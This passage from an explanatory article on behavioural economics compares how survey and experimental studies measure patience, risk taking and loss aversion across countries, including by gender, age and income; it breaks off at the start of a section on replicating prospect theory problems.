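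The questionnaires also contained a few mistakes. In most cases a single amount was wrong, and the team could still place respondents approximately from their earlier answers. It could not correct the Iranian version, where all the amounts in both tasks were ten times too large. In one of Uganda's language versions, only the gamble's prize was ten times too large, which made the gamble far more attractive than intended for 132 respondents.

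### How the answers become scores

Falk and colleagues expressed each staircase result and each self-rating in standard deviations from the world average and combined the two for each preference:

patience = 0.712 × staircase + 0.288 × self-rating

risk taking = 0.473 × staircase + 0.527 × self-rating

The weights come from an experiment with German students, in which this mix best predicted choices involving real money. According to the Global Preferences Survey's project page, the team had tested roughly 30 candidate questions for each preference.

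The patience score thus depends mainly on choices about money, while more than half of the risk score comes from how people describe themselves. Someone who is one standard deviation above average on both staircases and one below on both self-ratings would get 0.712 − 0.288 = 0.42 for patience but 0.473 − 0.527 = −0.05 for risk taking. The team then rescaled the scores so that the world average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

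### No question about losses

The GPS has no question about losses. The worst outcome of its only gamble is winning nothing, so the survey cannot provide a loss aversion coefficient for any country. Some respondents may have thought of losses when they rated their general willingness to take risks, but a single rating cannot show how much weight they gave those losses. The survey's other eight items are about altruism, trust, and how people repay kindness and unfairness.

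The GPS also uses only one probability and one delay, so it cannot separate δ from β, or diminishing utility from probability weighting. INTRA is better suited to this because it uses three delays and a range of probabilities, though it still separates them imprecisely.

### Patience and risk taking by region

Falk and colleagues report these regional averages, in standard deviations from the world average:

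| Region | Countries | Patience | Risk taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada and Australia | 3 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Western Europe | 11 | 0.49 | −0.11 |
| South and East Asia | 13 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Eastern Europe | 16 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| North Africa and the Middle East | 9 | −0.14 | 0.16 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11 | −0.16 | 0.34 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 13 | −0.21 | −0.03 |

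Two regions stand out for patience, while the averages for the other five all lie between −0.21 and 0. The ten most patient countries are all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world, and most of the ten are also rich. Scores are particularly high in Scandinavia.

The ten countries whose people are most willing to take risks are all in Africa or the Middle East, and most are south of the Sahara. People in sub-Saharan Africa are also impatient on average, while Western Europeans are patient but cautious. Across all 76 countries, average patience and average risk taking have a correlation of only 0.23. Among individuals in the same country, the correlation is similar, at 0.21, and is statistically significant in 71 countries.

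Gallup's interview methods could explain part of the pattern in patience. Gallup telephoned people in the United States, Canada, Australia and nearly all of Western Europe, but visited them in person throughout Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. Falk and colleagues describe South and East Asians as relatively impatient except in China, Japan and South Korea, which are also the only countries in that region where Gallup used the telephone (in China, for some of the interviews). Perhaps people find it easier to say over the phone that they would wait. Telephone interviews are more common in rich countries, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the phone from that of wealth. Still, the phone alone probably does not explain why patience is 0.9 standard deviations higher in the United States, Canada and Australia than in Latin America.

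Confusion could also have raised the risk scores in some countries. Someone who answers the staircase at random gets 16.5 on average, about the same as a risk-neutral person. Since most people are risk averse when they can only gain, random answers make a population look bolder than it is. This is probably not the main reason for sub-Saharan Africa's high score, because people who are bad at arithmetic should then also seem bolder than their compatriots. In almost every country, people who rate their mathematical skills as low instead have lower scores for risk taking.

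### Guessing a person's preferences from their nationality

Average risk taking differs significantly at the 1% level in 78% of the 2,850 possible pairs of countries, and average patience in 83%. These differences need not be large. With about 1,000 respondents per country, a gap of about 0.11 standard deviations is enough for significance if each sample is treated as a simple random draw.

Knowing a person's country only slightly improves a guess at their score, because differences between countries account for 9.0% of the variance in risk taking and 13.5% in patience. If the country is unknown, the best guess is the world average, and the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is one standard deviation. Once the country is known, the best guess is that country's average, which reduces the typical error to √(1 − 0.090) = 0.95 standard deviations for risk taking and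 √(1 − 0.135) = 0.93 for patience, improvements of 5% and 7%.

If scores follow a bell curve, guessing from nationality whether someone is above or below the world average would be right about 60% of the time for risk taking and 62% for patience. A coin toss would be right half the time.

Nationality is more informative when two countries' average preferences differ widely. Suppose one country has the average patience of the United States, Canada and Australia, and another has that of Latin America. A random person from the first would be more patient than one from the second about 76% of the time. For risk taking, the same comparison between sub-Saharan Africa and Eastern Europe gives 63%. These figures are approximate, particularly for patience, because individual scores extend much further above the world average than below it.

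### Gender, age and mathematical skill

Falk and colleagues also estimated how scores vary with gender, age and self-rated mathematical skill among people in the same country. Respondents rated their mathematical skill by how much they agreed, from 0 to 10, with the statement "I am good at math". The table presents these estimates as three comparisons, one for each trait, between people who are alike in the other two.

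| Comparison | Difference in patience | Difference in risk taking |
|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | −0.06 | −0.17 |
| Aged 65 instead of 25 | −0.23 | −0.47 |
| Mathematical skill of 8 instead of 2 | +0.17 | +0.28 |

Country, gender, age and mathematical skill together account for about 17% of the variation in each preference. Country alone accounts for 9% of the variation in risk taking, so the other three combined are roughly as informative about it as nationality. They add much less information about patience. Most of the variation in both preferences remains unexplained, although some of it is measurement error.

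Women are less willing to take risks than men in 72 of the 76 countries. The exceptions are Ghana, Iraq, Pakistan and Tanzania, and only Iraq has a statistically significant difference in the other direction. But sex is a weak guide to an individual's willingness to take risks. The gap is 0.17 standard deviations, so a random man is more willing to take risks than a random woman only about 55% of the time.

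The gender difference in patience is smaller and less consistent. Women are less patient than men in 68% of countries, but the difference is significant in only 32%. In Afghanistan, women are more patient than men by 0.27 standard deviations.

Willingness to take risks declines with age both in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and elsewhere. Patience rises and then falls with age in OECD countries, while in others it falls steadily. Falk and colleagues describe middle-aged people as the most patient, but their estimates for the whole sample imply a peak at about age 25. The GPS took place only once, so it cannot show whether people change as they age. Someone who was 65 in 2012 grew up in the 1950s, and may have been just as cautious at 25.

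People who rate their mathematical skills highly are more patient and more willing to take risks in nearly all countries. They may find it easier to see that a gamble or a delayed payment is a good deal. But some people prefer high numbers on any scale from 0 to 10, whether they are rating their mathematics, risk taking or patience, and this would create a correlation even if skill had no effect. This bias affects risk taking more than patience, because self-rating has a larger weight in the risk score.

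### Gender gaps in rich and poor countries

The gender gap in risk taking varies widely between countries. Measured in each country's own standard deviations, it is 0.39 in the Netherlands and 0.38 in the United States, but only 0.04 in Cameroon and 0.03 in Iran. Falk and Hermle (2018), in *Relationship of Gender Differences in Preferences to Economic Development and Gender Equality*, used the GPS to test two explanations with opposite predictions. If traditional roles make men and women different, the gaps should be smaller in rich and equal countries, where such roles are weaker. The gaps should be larger there if men and women have different inclinations but need money and freedom to act on them.

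Falk and Hermle found larger gender gaps in richer countries for all six traits in the survey. The gap's correlation with the logarithm of GDP per person was 0.37 for risk taking and 0.38 for patience. Its correlations with an index of gender equality were similar, at 0.34 and 0.43. When Falk and Hermle combined the six gaps into one measure, the correlation with log GDP per person rose to 0.67. That figure overstates the relationship for risk taking and patience, because the relationship is stronger for altruism and trust. Income accounts for about 14% of the variation in the risk gap, which leaves room for many exceptions. The gap is 0.40 in Egypt, for instance, and 0.07 in Germany, which is much richer.

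Falk and Hermle concluded that the evidence favours the second explanation. Matthias Doepke, an economist not involved in the study, praised it in Scientific American's *When Times Are Good, the Gender Gap Grows* but expected that neither explanation alone would summarise the data well. Later researchers have questioned both the role of gender equality and how Falk and Hermle measured it.

#### Is it wealth or equality?

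Rich countries also tend to have greater gender equality, so Falk and Hermle estimated the effect of each while holding the other constant. An increase of one standard deviation in log GDP went with an increase of 0.53 in the combined gap, and an increase of one standard deviation in gender equality went with an increase of 0.32. Both were statistically significant.

Cerioli and Formozov (2024), in *More on the Influence of Gender Equality on Gender Differences in Economic Preferences*, reproduced these results but objected to the equality index, which Falk and Hermle had built. It combines two published indexes with the ratio of women to men in the labour force and the years since women gained the vote. Both published indexes already include labour force participation, so the combined index counts it three times. The right to vote is also a rough indicator of equality; West German women,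 for example, needed their husbands' permission to work until 1977, almost 60 years after gaining the vote.

When Cerioli and Formozov used three established indexes instead, only the World Economic Forum's was still significantly related to the combined gap after they controlled for GDP, with a coefficient of 0.28. They also tested each of the six traits against each index. Only two of the 18 relationships were significant, and about one would be expected by chance. The relationship with GDP was more robust, although for risk taking and patience it was not significant when they controlled for the United Nations' Gender Inequality Index.

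That index is so closely related to economic development that it is hard to estimate their separate effects, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that equality has no effect. The study does show that the evidence for an effect of equality depends more on the choice of index than the evidence for an effect of wealth does. *A Systematic Review and New Analyses of the Gender-Equality Paradox* (Herlitz and colleagues, 2024) found that differences between men and women in personality and negative emotions are also larger where living conditions are better, and that economic indicators such as GDP predict them best. However, differences in mathematics and sexual behaviour are smaller in those countries.

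#### Regions and the quality of answers

The gaps may differ between cultural regions for reasons other than wealth or equality. Suppose the risk gap is 0.3 in every Western European country and 0.1 in every African one. Across all these countries, the gap would be strongly correlated with gender equality, but also with anything else that is more common in Western Europe. Within each region, the gap would be unrelated to equality. Statisticians use the term Simpson's paradox for a pattern in a whole data set that disappears or reverses within its parts.

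*Simpson's Gender-Equality Paradox* (Berggren and Bergh, 2025) reanalysed several studies of gender gaps and found this kind of pattern. Controlling for cultural region always weakened the relationship with gender equality, and sometimes removed or reversed it. This is a serious problem for the claim that equality causes the gaps. But if equality differs mainly between regions, controlling for region removes most of the differences that could reveal its effect.

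Berggren and Bergh also found that gender gaps are related to the quality of the data. If three in ten respondents answer at random, the difference between men's and women's averages shrinks by three tenths. Misunderstandings in poorer countries could therefore make the gaps look smaller there. Falk and Hermle tried to rule out a similar problem by controlling for how much each country's language differs from German, and their results hardly changed. However, language difference is a better measure of how hard the survey was to translate than of how carefully people answered. But random answers can't explain why women are more patient than men in Afghanistan, because they can shrink a gap but not reverse it.

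#### Do men and women move in opposite directions?

A larger gap need not mean that men and women are moving apart. In the University of Helsinki's *Refuting the gender-equality paradox*, the psychologist Ville-Juhani Ilmarinen calls the usual method "highly misleading". He and Jan-Erik Lönnqvist reanalysed three studies, including the one on economic preferences, and looked at men and women separately.

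In the GPS, both men and women are more patient in countries with more gender equality (correlations of 0.58 and 0.53). The gender gap in patience is larger in those countries because men's patience rises somewhat more steeply with equality than women's. Average risk taking is not significantly correlated with equality for men (−0.06) or women (−0.14). The gender gaps are still wider in more equal countries, but they are small compared with what men and women have in common. Across countries, men's and women's averages have a correlation of 0.97 for patience and 0.93 for risk taking.

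#### Are the gaps growing over time?

All of these studies compare countries at one point in time, and they may provide little evidence of what happens as a single country changes. Berggren argues in Uppsala University's *Western standards behind the gender-equality paradox* (2025) that researchers need long-term data or natural experiments to find out what equality reforms do.

Kotschy and Sunde (2026), in *Gender gaps in patience, risk-taking, trust, and prosociality are smaller among younger cohorts*, came closer to this by comparing people born in different decades. In the GPS, the gender gaps in patience and risk taking are about 0.02 standard deviations smaller for each later decade of birth. If gaps widened with development, we would expect them to be larger among younger people, who in most countries grew up with more wealth and equality than their grandparents.

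The GPS alone cannot separate the effects of birth decade and age, so Kotschy and Sunde also used the World Values Survey, which has repeated its questions in up to seven waves since 1981. The gap in patience shrinks there too, by about 0.01 per decade. The gap in risk taking shrinks only after they correct for how attitudes change with age.

Some of this decline may be an artefact. Kotschy and Sunde measured each gap as the absolute difference between the averages of men and women, and chance differences make this measure larger in small groups. If men and women did not actually differ, the average measured gap would still be about 0.25 standard deviations in groups with 20 of each, and about 0.10 in groups with 125 of each. A national sample of 1,000 has far fewer people born in the 1930s than in the 1980s, so the oldest groups would show larger gaps even if nothing had changed. Kotschy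 and Sunde got very similar results when they gave larger groups more weight, but weighting only reduces the problem. Their study is a good reason to doubt that gaps will widen as countries develop, but it is weaker evidence that they are already closing.

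## Lottery choices in 30 countries and in eight European populations

Two research teams gave each participant dozens of choices, compared with the GPS's single gamble, and paid out some of the choices in real money. L'Haridon and Vieider tested 2,939 students in 30 countries in 2011 and 2012. For *Individual characteristics associated with risk and time preferences* (2022), Meissner, Gassmann and colleagues surveyed representative samples from eight European countries in 2016.

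### Twenty-eight gambles in an hour

The 30 countries cover every inhabited continent, with between 61 students (Australia) and 204 (China) in each. Most of the students attended a large public university. Each session lasted about an hour and included 14 gambles with only gains, 13 with only losses and one with both. The largest prize was 30 euros and the largest loss was 20 euros, converted to local purchasing power.

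Except for the mixed gamble, each gamble came with a price list whose sure amounts rose in equal steps from the worst outcome to the best. The certainty equivalent was the midpoint between the last sure amount the student rejected and the first one they accepted. At the end, the experimenters drew one choice at random and paid it out. A student who always chose the higher average payoff could expect about 18 euros, including 4 euros for turning up. If the drawn choice involved losses, the student first received a sum equal to the largest possible loss, so nobody could lose their own money. Some students may have regarded that sum as a gift, and losing a gift may hurt less than losing one's own money.

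L'Haridon and Vieider chose this format partly because they object to INTRA's questions. A student who pays 40 dollars for a lottery and wins nothing has lost 40 dollars, so asking for a buying price turns a lottery with only gains into a gamble with both gains and losses. Loss aversion alone could then lower the offer. In the 30-country experiment, students chose between receiving a sure amount and receiving a gamble, so neither option could lose them money.

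### From switching points to parameters

In their main analysis, l'Haridon and Vieider treat value as linear, so a certainty equivalent gives the decision weight directly. If a student finds 5 euros as good as a one-in-eight chance of 20 euros, the weight on that chance is 5/20, or 0.25. The students answered such questions for chances from one eighth to seven eighths. To summarise the weights, l'Haridon and Vieider use a formula with two parameters:

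w(p) = exp(−b × (−ln p)^a)

The parameter a measures sensitivity to changes in probability. When a and b both equal 1, the weight equals the probability. If a is below 1, people overreact to the steps from impossible to possible and from likely to certain, and underreact to steps in between. A higher b lowers all the weights, which indicates pessimism about gains and optimism about losses.

Taking logarithms twice turns the formula into a straight line, ln(−ln w) = ln b + a × ln(−ln p), so two answers determine both parameters. Suppose a student values a one-in-eight chance of 20 euros at 5 euros, and a seven-in-eight chance of the same prize at 15 euros. The weights are 0.25 and 0.75, which gives a = 0.57 and b = 0.91.

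Real answers deviate somewhat from such a line. L'Haridon and Vieider assume that each certainty equivalent is the model's prediction plus a random error, which is larger when the gamble's outcomes are further apart. They then choose the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. To compare countries, they let each parameter depend on where the student lives.

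The mixed gamble measures loss aversion (λ) by offering even odds of a fixed win or a loss that varies from row to row. If a student accepts a loss of up to y for a possible win of x, then λ = (x / y) × w⁺(0.5) / w⁻(0.5), where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights for gains and losses. One mixed gamble is enough because the other 27 gambles have already determined the weights. But each student's λ depends on a single switching point, and any error in the weights also affects λ.

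The full version of the model also allows the value of money to curve as amounts increase. The experimenters could estimate this curvature because they varied the amounts at fixed odds, for example by offering even chances of 5, 10, 20 and 30 euros. According to l'Haridon and Vieider's *Supplement to “All over the map”* (2019), 20 euros are worth about 1.66 times as much as 10 to male American students. Allowing for this lowers the estimate of their pessimism from 1.05 to 0.83 and of their λ from 1.61 to 1.31, based on the same answers. For losses, the answers were too noisy to separate curvature from the weights reliably, which is a good reason to prefer the simpler model.

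### What students everywhere had in common

For all students together, a was 0.60 for gains and 0.64 for losses, b was 0.91 for gains and 0.94 for losses, and λ was 1.94. The table shows what these weights imply for gambles over 20 euros.

| Chance | Average gain or loss (euros) | Sure gain judged equally good | Sure loss judged equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in eight | 2.50 | 4.90 | 4.40 |
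| Even | 10.00 | 9.70 | 9.50 |
| Seven in eight | 17.50 | 15.30 | 15.40 |

The students sought risk when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and avoided it when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman had found the same pattern among 25 American students.

Sensitivity to the probability of a gain was below 0.9 in every country. For losses, the one clear exception was Guatemala, where the weights were almost equal to the probabilities. Students in every country were loss averse on average. Individuals varied widely, but l'Haridon and Vieider estimate that 82% have a sensitivity below 1 for gains and that 94% have a λ between 1 and 5.

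### Greater risk tolerance in poorer countries

The next table applies the supplement's estimates for male students to a prize of 20 euros. The last column gives the smallest possible win they would need to accept a 50% chance of losing 10 euros.

| Country | Value of a 1/8 chance | Value of a 1/2 chance | Value of a 7/8 chance | λ | Win required to risk 10 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3.20 | 8.90 | 15.80 | 1.47 | 17 |
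| United States | 3.10 | 9.10 | 16.10 | 1.61 | 18 |
| China | 3.90 | 9.60 | 16.00 | 1.71 | 18 |
| Vietnam | 5.20 | 10.40 | 16.10 | 1.82 | 17 |
| Ethiopia | 6.20 | 11.10 | 16.20 | 2.46 | 20 |
| Nicaragua | 6.90 | 11.50 | 16.20 | 2.88 | 22 |
| Nigeria | 8.60 | 10.70 | 13.40 | 2.75 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 4.30 | 11.00 | 17.30 | 2.86 | 23 |

Students in poorer countries were more willing to take risks, particularly when the chance of winning was small. Ethiopian men valued a one-in-eight chance of winning twice as highly as American men did, but the two groups valued a seven-in-eight chance about equally. Across all 30 countries, pessimism was about 0.04 lower for each halving of GDP per person. GDP remained a strong predictor when l'Haridon and Vieider controlled for geography, the quality of institutions, legal history and genetic diversity.

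Confusion explains part of this pattern. A student who switches at a random row has an average certainty equivalent of 10 euros for each of these gambles, which is too high for a small chance and too low for a large one. The Nigerian values lie closest to 10, and random errors were also largest there. But random answers cannot explain why students in Ethiopia and Nicaragua valued an even chance at more than 10 euros, and they should have lowered the value of a seven-in-eight chance there too.

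Another worry is that students in poor countries come from unusually rich families. L'Haridon and Vieider point to an experiment with a representative sample of rural Ethiopians, who were about as risk tolerant as the Ethiopian students. The GPS also found the greatest willingness to take risks in sub-Saharan Africa. High risk tolerance in poor countries is surprising because, within a country, richer people usually take more risks than poorer people.

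The United Kingdom is the main exception. Its 80 participants, most of them economics students at King's College London, resemble Nicaraguans more than Germans. In a pilot, the team found almost no differences between locations within a country after allowing for the participants' characteristics, but a sample drawn mostly from one college is still weak evidence for a national estimate.

#### More risk tolerant but also more loss averse?

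Students in poorer countries also had a higher λ, which rose by about 0.13 for each halving of GDP per person. Most of this rise comes from the way λ is calculated, which helps explain why it seems to contradict their tolerance of risk. Ethiopian men required a win of about 20 euros to risk 10, only slightly more than the 18 or so that American men required (last column of the table). But the Ethiopians weighted a 50% chance of winning at 0.55 and a 50% chance of losing at only 0.44, so in the model it takes a large λ to explain why they did not accept worse terms. If they had weighted probabilities as the Americans did, the same answer would have given a λ of 1.78 instead of 2.46.

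Poorer students were therefore more willing than richer ones to take risks in lotteries where they could only win, but not in lotteries where they could also lose. Whether this counts as strong loss aversion depends on the model. INTRA's win-to-loss ratios correspond to the last column, not to λ.

#### Differences between individuals

Differences between countries accounted for 13% of the variation in pessimism about gains, 6% in optimism about losses, and about 30% in sensitivity and in λ. The GPS figure for risk taking was 9%, but it is not directly comparable, because l'Haridon and Vieider separated random errors from the variation between people before calculating their shares. Gender, age, height, grades and field of study explained little of the remaining variation.

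Women were less sensitive to probabilities than men. The model's values for the three chances of winning 20 euros are 3.40, 8.50 and 15.00 euros for American women and 3.10, 9.10 and 16.10 euros for American men. Women were more cautious only when the chance of winning was moderate or large. Most of INTRA's gain lotteries offered a good chance of winning, so they would exaggerate how much more cautious women are overall. The 30-country experiment also found no significant gender difference in λ, whereas in INTRA women were more loss averse.

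### Hofstede's traits, measured student by student

L'Haridon and Vieider also measured Hofstede's traits in each student by having them rate statements on a five-point scale. One statement for uncertainty avoidance was "Standardized work procedures are helpful", and one for masculinity was that a professional career is more important for men than for women.

They then tested whether these traits predicted students' choices, allowing every country its own average level for each parameter. These are the results for λ:

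| Trait | Change in λ per point | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Power distance | −0.006 | 0.006 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.002 | 0.007 |
| Masculinity | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Only masculinity had a statistically significant relationship with λ, and the relationship was small. A masculinity score ten points higher was associated with an increase in λ of 0.13, about a tenth of the difference between the United States and Nicaragua. The traits were also only weakly related to how students weighted probabilities. Students with higher masculinity scores were somewhat less pessimistic about gains, and those who accepted unequal power were slightly less optimistic about losses.

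In INTRA, by contrast, loss aversion was higher in countries with more individualism, power distance and masculinity. The two studies probably do not agree on masculinity, although both link it to higher loss aversion. A masculinity score ten points higher would raise an American man's λ by about 0.12 through changes in his probability weights alone, even if he accepted exactly the same mixed gamble. That is nearly the whole effect of the higher score. INTRA's ratios do not adjust for probability weights, so the two studies found different things, though both call them loss aversion. They also measured masculinity differently, since none of INTRA's items for it compared the careers of men and women.

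The results probably differ mainly because INTRA compared countries, while l'Haridon and Vieider's test compares students within a country. Suppose that growing up in an individualistic society makes everyone there more loss averse, whatever their own opinions. Loss aversion would then be higher in individualistic countries, but the most individualistic students in each country would be no more loss averse than their classmates. The supplement's test would not detect this effect because it controls for differences between countries.

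Measurement error also weakens the supplement's test. It measures each student's values with a few statements and loss aversion with a single price list. Both measures are imprecise for one student, but the errors largely cancel out in a country's average. In addition, INTRA's students imagined losing up to 100 dollars of their own money, while the students in the experiment could lose at most 20 euros that they had just received.

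Loss aversion may therefore still differ between cultures, as INTRA claims, but the test counts against the simplest explanation, that people are loss averse because they personally hold the values Hofstede described.

The supplement's evidence on the link INTRA reported between Orthodox Christianity and loss aversion is inconclusive. Orthodox students' λ was 0.26 higher than that of Protestants in the same country, but the standard error was 0.18, so the true difference could easily be zero or twice as large.

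### Thirty-five choices in eight European countries

Meissner and colleagues wanted answers from ordinary adults rather than students. In the summer of 2016, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 15,055 members of its online panels in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The samples matched each country's population aged 18 to 65 by gender, age and region. The main analysis excludes 2,443 people who did not know their income or level of education, leaving 12,612.

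Everyone made 35 choices in four price lists. The table shows one row from each.

| List | Rows | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, near future | 7 | 80 euros in one week | 100 euros in six months |
| Discounting, later | 7 | 80 euros in six months and one week | 100 euros in 12 months |
| Risk aversion | 14 | Even chance of 50 or 40 euros | Even chance of 82 or 10 euros |
| Loss aversion | 7 | Even chance of winning 5 or losing 20 euros | Even chance of winning 150 or losing 90 euros |

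In the last row, option B adds 145 euros to the possible win and 70 to the possible loss. If value is linear, someone who finds the two options equally good has a λ of 145/70, or 2.07. Someone with present bias would prefer the earlier payment more strongly in the first list than in the second.

#### Who received money

The researchers told about 55% of participants that they had a 1% chance of receiving the outcome of one of their choices. 75 people received 54 euros on average. If the selected choice involved a loss, the researchers deducted it from an extra 100 euros they gave the participant. The other roughly 45% of participants made hypothetical choices with no chance of payment, including the tenth of the sample who saw amounts ten times as large.

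The survey randomly selected which participants could win money, so it also tests the effect of incentives. Participants with a chance of payment had a λ 0.19 lower than the others, an r 0.04 lower and an annual discount rate 6 percentage points higher. They were thus less risk averse, whereas Holt and Laury had found that real money makes people more risk averse. The low odds of payment may explain the difference. A 1% chance of about 54 euros is worth about 54 cents on average, and it makes even a "sure" payment unlikely.

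Participants received all payments by post on prepaid cards, so the earliest payment date was a week away. This is a serious weakness for measuring present bias, because nobody could choose to be paid the same day. The estimated β was 0.99, which indicates almost no present bias, but Meissner and colleagues warn that the delay probably hides some of it.

#### Handling inconsistent answers

About 16% of participants switched back and forth between A and B in at least one list. Meissner and colleagues kept them in the main analysis and let the model allow for two kinds of error. With probability κ, a person chooses at random. Otherwise the person compares the values of the two options, U_A and U_B, but is likely to misjudge them if they are close. The probability of choosing B is then

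P(B) = (1 − κ) × F((U_B − U_A) / μ) + κ/2,

where F is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1 and a larger μ means more misjudgement.

The estimated κ of 0.45 is too high to reflect only random choices. If people had chosen at random almost half the time, nearly everyone would have switched back and forth somewhere in 35 choices, which did not happen. κ probably also reflects differences in taste. The model assigns the same preferences to everyone with the same characteristics, so it treats an unusually cautious or bold person as someone who makes mistakes. Indeed, when the researchers excluded everyone who had switched back and forth, the model's baseline value for κ fell only from 0.49 to 0.39. Their main findings about preferences were largely unchanged.

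How a model treats errors can reverse a result. Participants also answered three trick questions that test whether people stop to think. Those who did better chose the safer gamble more often, which looks like greater risk aversion, but they were less risk averse in the model that allows for errors. As in the GPS, random answers make people look more willing to take risks, because someone who answers at random picks the safer gamble in seven of the 14 rows on average, as a risk-neutral person would.

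### Age, gender, income and education

Across all eight countries, the estimated r was 0.46, so an even chance of 100 euros or nothing is worth about 28 euros. The average λ was 1.93 and the annual discount rate was 28%, equivalent to a δ of 0.78. The λ is almost the same as the 1.94 from the 30-country experiment, but this is partly a coincidence, because the eight-country model has curved value and no probability weighting, while the 30-country model has probability weighting and linear value.

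Meissner and colleagues estimated how preferences vary with each characteristic while holding the others constant. The table gives approximate differences and leaves out those that were not statistically significant.

| Comparison | r | λ | Annual discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 instead of 25 | +0.08 | −0.24 | −4 points |
| Woman instead of man | +0.04 | +0.14 | −2 points |
| 20,000 euros more income a year | −0.02 | −0.04 | – |
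| Higher education degree | – | – | −3 points |

Older people and women were more risk averse, as in the GPS. Raising r by 0.08 lowers the value of the 100-euro gamble from about 30 euros to 25. But older people were less loss averse, so whether they seem more cautious than younger people depends on whether a gamble includes a loss. Men were slightly more present biased than women, and younger people slightly more than older people, while income and education made no significant difference.

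Meissner and colleagues also reviewed 144 earlier studies. Men were significantly less risk averse than women in 86 of 138 comparisons and significantly more risk averse in only three. The evidence on income is weaker. Richer people were less risk averse in 41 comparisons and more risk averse in nine, while 46 showed no significant difference. Only 19 comparisons were about gender and loss aversion. Men were less loss averse in eight, and ten showed no significant difference.

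The differences in discounting by age and gender contradict the GPS, in which older people and women were less patient. They probably result from the model rather than from people's choices about time. Suppose a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old, each with the r typical of their age, both find 80 euros now as good as 100 in six months. The model gives the 25-year-old (r of about 0.42) an annual discount rate of 30%. It gives the 65-year-old (r of about 0.50) a rate of 25%, because the extra 20 euros matter less when the value function is more curved. The same answer produces a difference of about 4 to 5 percentage points, as large as the whole estimated effect of age. The same calculation for men and women gives a difference of 2 points, which is also as large as the whole estimated effect of gender.

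A robustness check supports this explanation. When Meissner and colleagues estimated discounting assuming linear value, age and gender no longer had significant effects. More educated people were still more patient, and in this estimate richer people were too. The link between education and patience is much more secure than the links with age and gender.

Estimates of r ranged from 0.34 in Sweden to 0.68 in Poland, which makes the 100-euro gamble worth about 35 euros to a Swede and 11 to a Pole. Discount rates ranged from 22% in France to 51% in Romania. λ varied less, from 1.60 in Spain and Romania to 1.98 in the United Kingdom. People in Poland and Romania, the two poorest countries in the survey, were the most risk-averse, which is the opposite of the pattern among students in 30 countries. These results suggest that the student pattern, which runs from Ethiopia to the United States, may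 not hold among countries with smaller differences in income, but eight European countries are too few to overturn it.

### Long tasks compared with short surveys

Giving each person more choices can show why someone rejects a gamble. The GPS would show only whether an Ethiopian or an American has the higher certainty equivalent for a 50-50 gamble. In the 30-country experiment, most of the difference appeared at small probabilities, and it largely disappeared when a loss was possible. Repeated choices also reveal careless answers, which a staircase question hides.

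The 30-country study was smaller than the GPS, which surveyed about ten times as many people in a typical country and more than twice as many countries. With an average of 98 students per country, the standard error of a country's difference in λ from the United States is between 0.10 and 0.28, so most countries' exact ranks mean little.

Long tasks also demand more of participants. Meissner and colleagues used only even odds, described as coin tosses, because they expected people with little education to struggle with other probabilities, so their r combines curvature with probability weighting. L'Haridon and Vieider could separate the two, at least for gains, because they tested university students.

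## Classic choice problems repeated in 19 and 61 countries

L'Haridon and Vieider gave each student dozens of choices to estimate parameters. Kai Ruggeri, a researcher at Columbia University, has led two large collaborations with a simpler aim. They gave people a few well-known choice problems and counted how many in each country showed a predicted pattern. The first study was about risk and the second about delayed rewards.

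### Seventeen problems from 1979

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and 31 co-authors (2020) repeated 17 of the 20 problems that Kahneman and Tversky used to introduce prospect theory in 1979. The team left out two problems about holidays, partly because a trip to England may appeal more in some countries than in others, and a long one about insurance. The original participants were students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States, and 64 to 141 people answered each problem. In the summer of 2019, 4,098 people in 19 countries answered all 17 repeated problems online, in 13 languages.

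The 1979 problems used large, imaginary sums; 3,000 Israeli pounds was about a typical household's monthly income. The new study also used imaginary money and scaled the amounts to local incomes, so Americans saw 6,000 dollars instead of 3,000 pounds. The table shows six of the problems with the original amounts. In the last column, "most" means a statistically significant majority in all 19 countries combined.

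| Problem | Option A | Option B | Chose A in 1979 | Result in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% chance of winning 4,000 | 3,000 for sure | 20% | Most chose B |
| 4 | 20% chance of winning 4,000 | 25% chance of winning 3,000 | 65% | 51% chose A |
| 7 | 80% chance of losing 4,000 | Lose 3,000 for sure | 92% | Most chose A |
| 8 | 20% chance of losing 4,000 | 25% chance of losing 3,000 | 42% | 51% chose A |
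| 12 | Receive 1,000, then a 50% chance of 1,000 more | Receive 1,000, then 500 more for sure | 16% | Most chose B |
| 13 | Receive 2,000, then a 50% chance of losing 1,000 | Receive 2,000, then lose 500 for sure | 69% | Most chose A |

Kahneman and Tversky's argument rests on pairs of problems, which Ruggeri's team calls contrasts. Problem 4 is problem 3 with both chances of winning divided by four. Under expected utility theory, the older theory that multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, this should change nobody's choice. Someone who prefers 3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000 should also prefer a 25% chance of 3,000 to a 20% chance of 4,000. But many people choose the sure amount in problem 3 and the larger prize in problem 4, a pattern known as the certainty effect. By Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, lowering the probability from 100% to 80% reduces the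 decision weight from 1 to 0.61, while lowering it from 25% to 20% reduces the weight only from 0.29 to 0.26.

Another problem presents the gambles of problem 4 as a game with two levels. Players have a 25% chance of reaching the second level, and before the game starts they must choose whether the prize there will be 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000. The overall odds are the same as in problem 4, but people tend to ignore the first level and choose the "sure" amount. Kahneman and Tversky called this the isolation effect.

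The reflection effect is a reversal of preferences when gains become losses. Most people avoid the gamble in problem 3 and accept it in problem 7. Problems 12 and 13 offer the same final outcomes, either 1,500 for sure or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. People still tend to choose the sure amount when the problem describes a gain and the gamble when it describes a loss, which is a framing effect.

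### Replication by problem and by country

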